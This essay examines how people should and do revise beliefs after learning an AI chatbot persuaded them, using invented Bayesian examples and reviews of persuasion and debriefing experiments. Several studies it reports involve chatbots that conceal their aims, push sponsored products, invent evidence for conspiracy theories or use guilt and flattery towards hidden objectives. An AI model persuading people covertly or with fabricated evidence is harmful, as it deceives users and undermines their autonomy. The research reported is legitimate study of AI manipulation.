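White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a belief whose cause is also a good reason for it. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Many causes of belief are not good reasons. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction in the theory of meaning, while those who trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments, and having studied at Oxford was not a reason to think the distinction was sound.

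Vavova's main example resembles a debriefing. You watch a short video in a laboratory, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave so convinced that you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email to say that half the participants saw subliminal images that primed them to find the data compelling, and that they can't disclose which half you were in. The email raises the chance that you were primed from a mere possibility to 50%. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works and so you must have been in the unprimed half, because that reply assumes the belief now in doubt.

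Vavova concludes from this that if you have good reason to think you are mistaken about something, and that reason is independent of the belief and the arguments for it, you should adjust your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. "Mistaken" here includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. Under this principle, Carol can't say, "The chatbot argued for the charge and the charge is right, so I was lucky," but she can rely on the council's figures, provided she didn't get them from the chatbot.

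Some philosophers think such news shouldn't matter at all. Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin of the autonomy debate) suggested that someone whose upbringing led him to a well-supported belief could count that as good luck. Vavova objects that this would let a person ignore the discovery that someone had hypnotized him into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine.

White takes the worry more seriously. As Vavova reports his view, learning that you believe something because of your education is troubling only because it reveals that other capable people disagree. Suppose the researchers had given half the town a chatbot that argued against the charge, and those people now oppose it. White would attribute Carol's worry to their disagreement with her, while Vavova would attribute it to the unreliable way both groups formed their views. Persuasion experiments seem to favour Vavova's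 explanation, because if every participant had talked to the same chatbot and now agreed, their agreement wouldn't make its argument any more trustworthy.

White also warns that if people always need independent proof that their reasoning is reliable, they will end up doubting everything. Vavova's principle avoids this by requiring revision only when they have independent reason to suspect an error. This affects what a debriefing should tell people. Learning that the AI would have argued just as well for the opposite view is a strong reason for suspicion, but learning that it was trying to persuade them may be only a weak one, since people with good evidence also try to persuade.

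Another reply relies on *permissivism*, the view that two people can sometimes respond differently to the same evidence without either being irrational. If that view is right, Carol needn't be troubled that another conversation might have left her opposed to the charge. This reply helps most with the part of her view about what the town owes people who can't drive, because reasonable people weigh that differently. But Vavova points out that learning of an influence can still reveal that a person broke her own standards. Carol did so if she normally hears both sides before taking a view on council business, since she didn't hear both this time.

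A person can also look into the news instead of ignoring it or dropping the belief. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the person then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. Spending an evening with the council's figures, as Carol did, is a sensible response to that kind of case.

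### Two kinds of objection

Suppose a clinic tests a patient's blood for diabetes without asking him, and the test is positive. He can rightly complain, but he would be foolish to ignore the result. His complaint is a *moral objection*, which concerns how the clinic treated him. If he learned instead that the clinic's machine reads positive for nearly everyone, he would have a *reliability objection*, and he should stop trusting the result unless another test confirms it.

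Carol's complaint that the chatbot used her father without her consent is a moral objection. She can object as strongly as she likes and remain just as confident in her belief. If she complains that the chatbot would have argued equally well for the other side, she has a reliability objection, and she can't coherently stay as confident unless she has independent grounds for the belief. Without them she can still keep some confidence, because an unreliable argument may still give her some reason to believe its conclusion.

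One fact can support both objections. The chatbot hid its aim from Carol, which was disrespectful and also kept her from discounting what it told her. If she says only that she "didn't like the secrecy", a researcher can't tell whether her belief should have changed.

Her independent grounds also need some scrutiny. The chatbot had made her think of the charge as a bus scheme, so when she opened the council's report she may have gone straight to the pages on buses. In this way, the chatbot can influence which figures she finds, even if it never mentioned them. Her check would be better if she also looked up what would most worry someone on the other side.

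### A worked example

We can assign a probability to Carol's forecast that enough people will use the evening buses to keep them running after the first year, but not to her view of what the town owes people who can't drive. All the figures here are invented.

Before the conversation, Carol thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true. The chatbot then makes a strong case for it. She assumes the chatbot is a neutral adviser, so she thinks she would be four times as likely to hear a case this strong if the claim were true as she would if it were false. She therefore multiplies her odds by four, which moves them from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance.

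The researchers then tell her that the AI argues whichever side they assign, and that they chose the side by tossing a coin. It produces a case this strong 90% of the time when the claim it defends is true and 75% of the time when the claim is false, so the ratio should have been 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. Carol has to multiply her original odds by 1.2 instead of 4, which gives odds of 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, about 55%.

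So 25 of the 30 points she gained came from misjudging the source. The other five remain because this AI argues slightly better for true claims than for false ones. If it argued equally well for both, her confidence would return to 50%.

Carol can now check whether the chatbot's statements were true. Suppose it makes a strong case for 90 of every 100 true claims, and 80 of those cases contain only true statements while 10 include something invented. It also makes a strong case for 75 of every 100 false claims, and 30 of those contain only true statements while 45 include something invented. If Carol finds that everything it told her was true, the ratio becomes 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7, and her belief should rise to 73%.

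She could instead look for evidence the chatbot had no part in choosing, such as a survey of every town with a similar charge. Suppose such a survey would be favourable 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A favourable result would then have a ratio of 4, which she can multiply by the 1.2 as long as the chatbot's material didn't come from the same survey.

| What Carol knows about the argument | Ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
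|---|---|---|
| She takes it for a neutral adviser's | 4 | 80% |
| The AI argues whichever side it is given | 1.2 | 55% |
| The same, and all its statements are true | 2.7 | 73% |
| The same, and it invented at least one | 0.22 | 18% |
| It argues either side, but a full survey is favourable | 4.8 | 83% |
| It argues either side, and a full survey is unfavourable | 0.3 | 23% |

She can look up the towns the chatbot named to check whether it made up its figures, but this won't show her which towns it left out. The favourable survey therefore raises her belief more than the fact-check does.

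Carol would report 83% on the survey, almost the same as before the debriefing. Someone who had ignored the debriefing would still report 80%. A rating scale would barely distinguish them, even though Carol has replaced her reasons and the other person is still relying on an argument he should no longer trust.

Carol would need to get these rates from the researchers, who could estimate them by having the AI argue both sides of questions whose answers they already know.

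### What each method should do to the belief

If the chatbot used accurate but selected facts, each fact is still evidence. Carol should keep believing that ridership rose in the towns it named, but stop treating those towns as typical. True statements can support a false conclusion, as some did in the conspiracy experiments. How much confidence she should lose in the chatbot's conclusion depends on how much it had to choose from, since almost any plan will have worked somewhere if enough towns have tried it. If a skilled advocate with access to all the evidence can offer only two small towns, there were probably no better examples, which can even count against the claim.

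Fabricated facts stop being evidence once the person knows they were fabricated. If they were her only evidence, she should return to her original confidence in the claim. She should also doubt the chatbot's other statements until she has checked them. Whether her confidence should fall below its original level depends on when the AI makes things up. If it invents statistics equally often for true and false claims, she has no reason to lower it further. In the example, the AI invents statistics mostly when the claim it is arguing for is false, so catching it in an invention lowers her confidence from 50% to 18%.

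Flattery and pressure often add no evidence, so a person who learns about them may still have the same grounds for the belief. The person can then ask how much of the change those grounds account for. Carol could set aside her worry about her father and ask how convincing she finds the ridership figures alone. If they would have taken her from 30 to 45, the other 20 points came from the worry. She needn't give up all 20, because her father's situation does bear on whether the town should pay for buses, though not on whether other people will ride them.

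Whether a sponsored recommendation counts against a product depends on how the product was chosen. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored eBooks at random, so a reader who learns of the sponsorship should disregard the recommendation, but she has no reason to think the book is worse than any other. If she has already read a chapter and enjoyed it, she can keep that opinion. Outside an experiment, companies choose what to promote, and if they mostly pay to promote things that wouldn't sell otherwise, the recommendation is evidence against the product.

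### Dropping a belief without blaming the method

Approving of a method doesn't commit anyone to its conclusion. A jury can think the prosecutor argued fairly and still acquit after hearing the defence. Similarly, the traders' counterargument changed Anita's mind about the charge, but she still approved of the chatbot's method.

A correction can also be a reason to lower confidence in a belief. Suppose a chatbot quoted a council's official ridership forecast, and the council later found an error in it. Anyone who relied on the forecast should be less confident in what they concluded from it, even though the chatbot did nothing wrong by quoting it.

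People may also drop a view because they never took the AI's word for anything. A student preparing for a debate might ask a chatbot for the best possible case for the charge, find himself half convinced, and return to his old view afterwards. Because he treated the conversation as practice, he never accepted the chatbot's claims as testimony and has nothing to withdraw. He can reasonably call the conversation excellent practice. But if the chatbot showed him a good argument he had never considered, he should give it some weight, even though he was only practicing.

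Anita's answers would make less sense together if she had dropped the belief because she thought the chatbot's argument was worthless as evidence, but approved of the method because it gave her good reasons. Those two judgements conflict, though they wouldn't if by "approve" she meant only that the chatbot had been polite.

People whose two answers agree can also have poor reasons for them. The student who felt foolish was right to go back to his original number if he did so because the AI's case had turned out to be weak evidence, but embarrassment alone is no reason to change his forecast. Des would have given the same two answers if he had just enjoyed a well-made argument without looking up any of its points, but he would have had much less to support them.

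Researchers therefore have to ask for the reason behind each answer. They need to find out what the person now thinks supports her belief, and whether she thinks the AI wronged her, misled her or both. On one account Bondy mentions, a belief's basis is whatever the person would offer in its defence, so an open question would record it. But on the dispositional account, she could cite the council's figures while relying on something else. Asking what she would think if the figures turned out to be wrong would help to check this.

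## What happens to beliefs when the method is revealed

When the researchers tell Carol that the chatbot would have argued for the parking charge whatever the facts were, she has a reason to lower her confidence. People don't always act on such reasons. Several experiments have tested this by asking for a belief or a choice, revealing how the influence worked, and then asking again or comparing groups. The results range from no detectable change to a fall to below where people had started.

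### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, which psychologists call *belief perseverance*. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, then gave them fake scores that had been set in advance. After revealing this in a debriefing, the researchers asked participants how well they thought they had really done and how good they were at the task. People who had been told they did well still rated themselves above people who had been told they did badly.

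In a second experiment, observers who watched someone receive the false score and then the debriefing also held on to their first impression of that person's ability. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard then tried a fuller debriefing that discussed belief perseverance, and it generally removed participants' mistaken views of their own ability.

One explanation is that people think of reasons for a result as soon as they hear it. Someone who is told she is good at spotting genuine notes may remember that friends confide in her, or that she did well in psychology at school. After the experimenter withdraws the score, those memories still seem to support the same conclusion.

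Something similar could happen to Carol. When the chatbot wrote about hospital stops, she may have remembered an appointment her father missed because nobody could drive him. A debriefing about the chatbot's instructions would not change that memory.

In the 1975 experiments the score was worthless, so any belief that still depended on it was a mistake. But a chatbot's argument may contain true statements, and the reasons a person adds may be good ones. If Carol still supports the charge after the debriefing, she could be making the same error as the participants in those experiments, or she could be right to keep supporting it.

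### Keeping the book or taking the dollar

Salvi and colleagues measured choices rather than opinions. They had 2,012 regular eBook readers pick a title from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. One of the four chatbots showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The other three were instructed to persuade.

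| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Fall in the share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | about 5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 5.0 points |
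| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | about 5 points |

After picking a book, participants chose between keeping it and taking a dollar. They chose again after learning which books had sponsors and what the experiment was about, and this second choice determined their bonus. The researchers offered one dollar because almost everyone in a pilot study took the money when the offer was two.

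Only 30 to 39% of participants, depending on the group, had initially kept their book, so a fall of five points amounts to between about an eighth and a sixth of those people. The fall is also a net figure, so if a few participants switched from the dollar to the book, more than five in a hundred must have switched the other way.

These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book. They made up 38.8% of the group that talked to the openly persuasive chatbot. If none of them changed their minds, the fall among those who had chosen a sponsored book was about eight points (5 ÷ 0.612).

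However, the chatbot's steering may not be why people gave up a book. If it were, the fall should have been larger where the steering worked better. But the chatbot that hid its intentions steered far fewer people to sponsored books, and the fall in its group was about the same. Perhaps learning about the persuasion put some people off whatever they had chosen, though the estimates aren't precise enough to settle this.

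Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the debriefing would make no difference. They interpret the fall as *reactance*, the resistance people show when they feel pushed. But the fall could also have happened without any resentment. A reader who had counted the chatbot's praise in the book's favour should stop doing so once she knows that a random sponsorship prompted it, and she might then prefer the dollar.

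The search engine group provides a rough check on whether people answer differently the second time anyway. People in that group also chose twice and learned about sponsored books, and their choices barely changed. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other don't show that the groups differ, and the gap between 3.2 and 1.2 points is small.

The most puzzling result is that the debriefing affected the group with the warning and labels as much as the people who had known nothing, even though this group already knew that the chatbot would promote certain books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Their scores for identifying the promoted books support this. On a measure where 100% would mean naming only sponsored books, they averaged 35.1%, which was better than any other group but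 still low. Belief endorsement requires a person to know how her belief arose, and evidently a label doesn't guarantee that she will.

### Conspiracy beliefs after a correction

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reversal. It is the revised version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and covers four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again.

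Participants who had heard the case *for* the theory then read the disclosure, confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, went through the second AI's rebuttal and gave a third rating.

In Study 1, average belief rose by 13.6 points during the first conversation and fell by 19.2 points after the debriefing, ending 5.8 points below where it started. (The figures don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the 13.6 for participants' starting beliefs.) The pattern was the same in Study 2, which used the standard commercial version of GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

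Study 4 used four newer models. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, three of them raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Costello and colleagues report that the correction again reversed the effect of arguing for a conspiracy, though they don't give the size of the reversal in the main article.

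An individual's ratings could change a lot. One participant in Study 2 initially put the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49%. The participant raised this to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then lowered it to 10% after the correction.

The experiments can't show that learning how an AI produced a belief makes people abandon it, because everyone who received the disclosure also received the rebuttal. Confirming the statement about false claims might also have revealed what answer the researchers expected, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such expectations have little effect in online experiments.

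Learning that an argument was unreliable should normally return people to their original belief, but these participants ended with lower ratings than they started with. The rebuttal could explain the extra drop, since it resembled the Study 1 conversations in which an AI argued against a conspiracy from the start, and those lowered belief by 12.1 points. The disclosure could also explain it, if people assumed that an AI invents evidence mainly when the position it is defending is false.

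In Study 4, participants whose AI had argued *against* the conspiracy also had a corrective conversation and gave a third rating. Their new doubts persisted, which suggests the content of the correction matters. If talking to a second AI about the first one's errors were enough to undo any persuasion, these participants should have drifted back towards the conspiracy. This isn't strong evidence, because the second AI probably had less to correct, and it's unclear from the article whether these participants also read the written disclosure.

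A debriefing that works by rebutting false claims may do little for someone like Carol, whose chatbot said only true things. In the first three conspiracy studies, too, most of the AI's claims for a theory were accurate. Fact-checks rated 26.5% of them false in Study 1 and 22.8% in Study 2. In the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief still rose by about 11 points. In Study 3, the AI was told to use only truthful arguments, which cut the share of false claims to 5.9%, and belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. A second AI could correct a misleading selection of facts by supplying the missing ones, but it was told to look for false claims.

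Participants gave their third rating straight after the correction. Whether they would have given the same answer a month later is unknown.

### What participants thought of the AI beforehand

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to rate the AI. In Study 1, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy rated the AI more highly than people who had heard the case against. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 in the other group, and the amount of new information 6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14. They also found it more collaborative. The two groups rated their AIs about equally biased, and trust in generative AI rose in both, slightly more among those who had heard the case for the conspiracy. Study 2 produced similar ratings.

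Combining all four studies reverses the result. In conversations where the AI argued its assigned side, the AI that argued against conspiracies scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on the combined ratings. This advantage didn't vary significantly with how many false claims the AI made, so accuracy doesn't obviously explain the change. The claim that people prefer the misleading AI therefore holds for Studies 1 and 2, but not for all four combined.

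These ratings don't measure method endorsement, because participants gave them immediately after the first conversation, before they learned that the AI may have fabricated evidence. The consent form had said that information in the study might not be accurate, but that is a much weaker warning than saying that an AI had permission to invent it. Participants didn't rate the arguments again after learning this, so the studies don't show whether someone who had called them strong was then furious or still thought they were clever.

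### Suggestions that people wrote into their own essays

Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied a less overt form of influence in a March 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues with an AI that offered to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and participants' attitudes moved towards that side.

Telling participants after they had finished writing that the suggestions were biased did not reduce the shift in their attitudes, and neither did warning them beforehand. Most participants hadn't noticed the bias or its influence on them. The information in the suggestions didn't fully account for the shift.

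These unchanged attitudes don't show endorsement, just as a repeated 65 from Carol wouldn't. Some participants may have thought about the news and decided that their essay was right anyway, while others may have assumed that the news applied only to people who are easier to influence.

### Why the results differ

Revealing the method was followed by a complete reversal in the conspiracy studies, a modest fall in the eBook experiments, and no reduction in the autocomplete experiments. The studies differ in several ways, any of which could partly explain the different results.

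The most obvious difference between the studies is what participants learned from the debriefing. In the conspiracy studies, they learned detailed reasons to think the claim was false. In the eBook study, they learned which titles were sponsored, but because sponsorship was random, this was not evidence about a book's quality. People who had used the biased autocomplete learned that the suggestions were biased, but this didn't refute the arguments in their essays.

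Smith and colleagues provide some evidence on what disclosure does without a point-by-point rebuttal. They told participants that a chatbot had used manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden objective, and named the objective. Among those who had received no warnings during the chat, the average rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" fell from 4.24 to 3.63. So disclosure can change people's assessments by itself, but these people did not abandon the advice altogether. (The objectives were harmful ones, such as nudging people towards risky investments, so naming the objective also gave participants some evidence against the advice.)

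The studies also differed in how much of the argument participants had built themselves before the researchers revealed the method. In the first conspiracy study, the AI wrote about 820 words per conversation and participants wrote about 120. Most of the case for the theory came from the AI, and a rebuttal could target that case directly. People writing an essay with autocomplete had to accept each suggestion and fit it into their own argument. They may later have remembered the argument as theirs, much as the participants in 1975 kept the explanations they had supplied for a false score.

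This would also explain why learning about the bias had so little effect. A debriefing gives someone a reason to reconsider only if she thinks the influence applied to her. Carol can look back at her conversation and see where the chatbot brought up her father again, but someone who accepted half a sentence here and there has no such moment to find.

Finally, the measures differ in sensitivity. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who becomes slightly less confident can move the slider by three points, but a choice between a book and a dollar misses most small changes. A reader who values a book at $5 before the debriefing and $3 after it will choose the book both times. Most participants had already taken the dollar, so if the debriefing made them value the book even less, their second choice couldn't show it.

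The conspiracy studies show how much the choice of measure matters. In Study 4, conversations arguing for a conspiracy and those arguing against one moved private belief by nearly the same amount in opposite directions. But arguing against a conspiracy had a large effect on what people said they would post on social media, while arguing for one had little.

The content of the debriefing is probably the largest factor, because only the conspiracy studies gave people specific evidence against what they had come to believe, and only they found a full reversal. But nobody has tested this by keeping the persuasion method and the measure the same while changing only the debriefing's content. A conspiracy study that gave some participants the disclosure without the second conversation would be a good start.

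### Telling people before or during the conversation

Other experiments reveal the method before or while the belief changes. Their results show whether disclosure affects that change, which can be mistaken for evidence about endorsement.

In the campaign experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, some participants saw the chatbot's instructions before talking to it, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its goal. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure and 13.1 among those who saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the label. People who had read the instructions reported arguing back more in their heads.

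About half of the persuasion survived disclosure, but the informed participants had no earlier change of mind to judge. The instructions altered how they listened, and their beliefs changed less. Someone who reads the instructions after moving by 12 points has to decide whether to undo that change, and the experiments on perseverance give reason to think that this is harder. Even the informed participants' 6.3-point change doesn't show endorsement, since people can be swayed by an argument they know to be one-sided and regret it later.

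Smith and colleagues tested disclosure during the conversation, using an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice told participants that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase and an explanation of how it might be influencing them. The tags were reliable because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the tags were based on that choice. Participants with DISARM moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden objective, compared with 15.3 points for those who used the same chatbot without it.

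This is close to the running commentary that Carol would need under Christman's 1991 account of autonomy, which asks whether a person would have resisted a change if she had paid attention to how it was happening. Most of the average shift disappeared when people could see what the chatbot was doing. That suggests that many of those who talked to it without DISARM would have resisted if they had seen this too, though the result doesn't show which ones. However, the notices also judged the replies to be manipulative, and a neutral commentary that only described them might have prevented less of the shift.

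Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups. The DISARM tags kept the chatbot from changing participants' views much, but that group still became more confident in those views.

The same experiment also compares learning about manipulation early with learning about it late. At the end, the researchers told both groups about the chatbot's tactics and hidden objective. Even after this debriefing, people who had used DISARM rated the advice as less accurate than the other group did (3.15 versus 3.93) and reported a weaker intention to act on it (2.81 versus 3.63). The debriefing therefore did not have the same effect as warnings during the conversation. Belief perseverance could explain the gap, but so could the extra detail in DISARM, which had pointed to individual phrases, while the debriefing described the chatbot more generally.

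Early disclosure doesn't always prevent a change. In the eBook experiments, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when they saw the warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Warnings about biased autocomplete also had no detectable effect. The disclosures that worked gave people more information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read what the chatbot would argue and how, and DISARM's users could see each tactic as it appeared. A shopper who knows that "some products" have sponsors still has to work out that the chatbot's lukewarm description of another book is part of the sales pitch.

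### Whether anyone has asked about both

No report of the experiments described here mentions asking the same people, after a debriefing, both whether they stood by the belief and whether they approved of the method, though several experiments came close.

| Experiment | Belief or choice after disclosure | View of the method after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy conversations | Belief, after disclosure and rebuttal together | None; participants rated the AI earlier |
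| eBook shopping | Choice between the book and a dollar | None reported |
| Campaign chatbot | Policy attitude, but the disclosure came before the chat | Ratings of the campaign, with the same early disclosure |
| Advice chatbot, with or without DISARM | Ratings of the advice and intention to act on it, but not the belief itself | Whether the hidden objective was morally wrong; answers not reported |
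| Advice chatbots with harmful or helpful hidden incentives | None; participants rated the belief earlier | Whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong |

The campaign experiment is the only one in which informed people rated both the policy and the campaign's conduct. But these participants read the instructions before the conversation, so they never had to reconsider a belief in light of new information. They rated their support for the policy but were not asked whether they thought they were right to have come to support it.

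The last experiment in the table, by Shen and colleagues, asked a moral question at the right point, after the reveal. But the question was about the chatbot's *incentive*, and a person can judge the incentive and the method differently. Some of the chatbots used tactics such as guilt or flattery to steer people towards something good for them. A participant might see nothing wrong with the goal of getting her to look after her health, but still object to the chatbot making her feel guilty. To record that objection and whether her belief changed, the researchers would have needed, after the reveal, to ask about the tactics and give her the belief slider a third time.

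## What people's ratings of a method measure

Even if researchers asked Carol after the debriefing whether she approved of how the chatbot persuaded her, her answer would be ambiguous. She could be judging the method, or judging the parking charge and rating the chatbot well because it led her to a view she now likes. Surveys about nudges suggest that people do some of both.

### The same nudge with different goals

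A common nudge is to enrol employees in a pension scheme automatically and let them opt out. Complaints about coercion came mostly from the left when David Cameron's fairly conservative government in Britain began using nudges, and mainly from the right when Barack Obama's administration set up a similar programme in the United States. *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, 2017) tested whether people who condemn a nudge are partly objecting to its goal or to the politician behind it.

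In their first study, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, one of which was telling people how others behave in the same situation. Most descriptions came with a randomly chosen example of how officials could use the nudge. Some participants read that it could get more high earners to claim a tax break, a goal that appeals to conservatives, while others read that it could get more people on low incomes to claim food assistance, which appeals to liberals. The researchers then asked participants to put the example aside and judge the nudge as a policy tool in general. Two questions asked how much they supported it and how much they opposed it. Four more asked whether it seemed manipulative, coercive, unethical or ethical. The researchers averaged the six answers.

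Participants failed to put the example aside. Both liberals and conservatives rated the nudges higher when the example matched their own politics. Three smaller studies tested for the same pattern using only automatic enrolment. The middle columns below show, in standard deviations of the ratings, how much higher a strongly partisan person would rate a nudge when the example or president came from their own side. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.62 would lift an average rating above about 73% of the others.

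| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative goal, across five nudges | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 US adults | Whether Obama's or Bush's administration enforced a pension law | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food assistance or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 US mayors | Classes on safe sex or on intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

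The first study provides most of the evidence. In the second, the researchers left out 73 people who already knew about the pension law, and including them raises the P value to 0.12. The mayors' result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the researchers used a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass. The largest effects come from the smallest samples, so they are the least precise. These effects don't suggest that experienced officials are less prone to the bias, but they can't show that officials are more prone to it.

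The first two studies also had participants rate nudges without any partisan information. In the first, the description gave no specific goal, and in the second, it said only that "lawmakers" had enforced the pension law. The partisan gap disappeared, with a correlation between participants' politics and their ratings of 0.00 in the first study and −0.06 in the second. Liberals and conservatives therefore didn't seem to disagree about the nudges themselves when the description didn't mention a specific goal or a president.

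Tannenbaum and colleagues explain this as *attribute substitution*, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. On this account, people asked the hard question of whether it is fair to influence others through default settings instead answer whether poor families should get food assistance, which most of them have already decided.

The pension study's results have a more charitable explanation. A liberal might think automatic enrolment is harmless when Obama's officials run it but risky when Bush's do, and it is reasonable to consider who controls a method when deciding whether to allow it. This explanation works less well for the first study, where the examples differed in their goals and didn't name a politician.

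### How far approval follows the goal

People do have views about methods. When the description included a goal, the correlation between liking the goal and liking the nudge was 0.30, so attitudes to the goal account for about 9% of the variation in ratings (0.30 squared). Some of the rest is noise, but some reflects principle. Participants who thought the government should leave people alone rated nudges lower, with a correlation of −0.22 when there was no example. The correlation shrank to −0.10 when an example gave participants a goal to react to.

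Tannenbaum and colleagues also cite surveys in which people rated bans and mandates well below nudges, even when the bans and mandates served more popular goals. If people judged a method only by its goal, they would have rated those bans and mandates above the nudges.

The participants in these studies had formed their political views long before they read about a nudge, whereas Carol came to support the parking charge because of the chatbot. If supporting a goal makes people more lenient about the methods used to reach it, a chatbot that persuades people will also raise their ratings of its methods, even if it never mentions persuasion. The nudge studies only make this plausible, and nobody has shown it with AI.

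Even a modest effect would distort the earlier invented figures, where 25 people in 100 keep the belief and reject the method, and 10 drop the belief and approve of the method. Suppose one in five people in each group lets their view of the charge decide their answer about the method. Five people like Carol now report that they approve, and two people like Anita report that they don't. Approval of the method rises from 55% to 58%, and the share giving both endorsements rises from 45% to 50%. The number showing a dissociation falls from 35 to 28, although nobody's real opinion of the chatbot has changed.

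People's opinions of the method could also affect what they say about the goal. Someone who is furious about the debriefing might say the parking charge is a bad idea because she doesn't want to give the chatbot any credit. The nudge studies can't show how common that is, because they varied the goal and measured opinions of the method.

### Whom the method is aimed at, and what people compare it with

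People rating a public policy are usually thinking about what the government should do to everyone, whereas Carol has to rate something that a chatbot did to her. *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (Gold, Lin, Ashcroft and Osman, 2020) comes closer to her situation by examining whether people support nudges as a way of changing their own behaviour. People can hold different standards for themselves and for others. Someone might welcome a nudge that gets other drivers to slow down but resent one aimed at him, or want help with his own saving but think the government has no business influencing anyone else's.

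Agreeing to a method in advance is different from judging it afterwards. Someone who imagines a nudge towards saving more doesn't yet have a changed belief that could affect her answer. But she may misjudge how the influence will feel, as may someone who gives consent before a chat.

Ratings also depend on what people compare the method with. *Are "Nudges" Getting a Fair Shot?* (Davidai and Shafir, 2020) contrasts *separate evaluation*, where people judge one policy on its own, with *joint evaluation*, where they judge two or more side by side. A nudge can look acceptable alone but worse next to an information campaign that leaves people to reason for themselves.

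Ratings of Carol's chatbot would have the same problem. Its use of her father looks sly next to a council leaflet listing the arguments on both sides, but fairly honest next to a chatbot that invented ridership figures. A questionnaire that describes other methods before asking about hers could therefore raise or lower her rating, depending on which ones it includes. A questionnaire that leaves them out isn't neutral either, because Carol will compare the chatbot with whatever comes to mind. She will probably judge it more harshly if she thinks of a friend than if she thinks of a car salesman.

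Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest joint evaluation, in which people see a nudge alongside examples from across the political spectrum, because direct comparison makes it easier to discount information that would otherwise bias them. Carol could similarly be shown a second transcript in which the same chatbot talks another resident out of supporting the charge, perhaps by dwelling on his daughter's struggling café. If she thinks that conversation was manipulative and hers was not, her approval of the chatbot's method probably depends a lot on her views about buses.

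Their other suggestion is to leave out the partisan information. That can't work for Carol, who knows what the chatbot was arguing for. It can work when researchers describe the tactics to people who have never used the chatbot, without saying what it argued for. Those people's ratings would show what they think of the tactics in general, but not whether Carol accepts what happened to her.

### What people say persuaded them

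Some AI studies let people describe an argument in their own words, which at least shows what they had in mind. *Just the Facts*, the study discussed earlier in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, has the most detailed data of this type. After their final belief rating, participants wrote a sentence or two about why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. One of the researchers and an AI model each listed recurring themes, and the researchers merged the two lists into 15 themes. Six were favourable, including good evidence, expertise and politeness, and nine were critical, including bias, repetition, a cold tone and distrust of AI in general.

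GPT-4o then checked every response for each theme separately, with instructions to mark a theme as absent if it was unsure. When the researchers read through the unexpected results, they found some recurring mistakes. For instance, GPT-4o sometimes recorded praise for the AI's evidence when the person had said there wasn't any.

People whose belief fell mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. *Just the Facts* reports that 34.5% of participants, persuaded or not, praised the evidence or reasoning, excluding one version of the experiment in which the AI was told not to use any. Since only 11.2% of the unpersuaded said anything favourable, roughly 53% to 63% of those whose belief fell must have praised the evidence or reasoning.

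The version without evidence helps check whether these comments reflect what the AI actually did. Only 5.2% of people in that group praised its evidence or reasoning. They were more likely to complain that it lacked evidence (18.1%, compared with 7.3% elsewhere) and that it strayed from the topic or stayed superficial (24.1%, compared with 4.3%). GPT-4o had no information about which version each person had seen.

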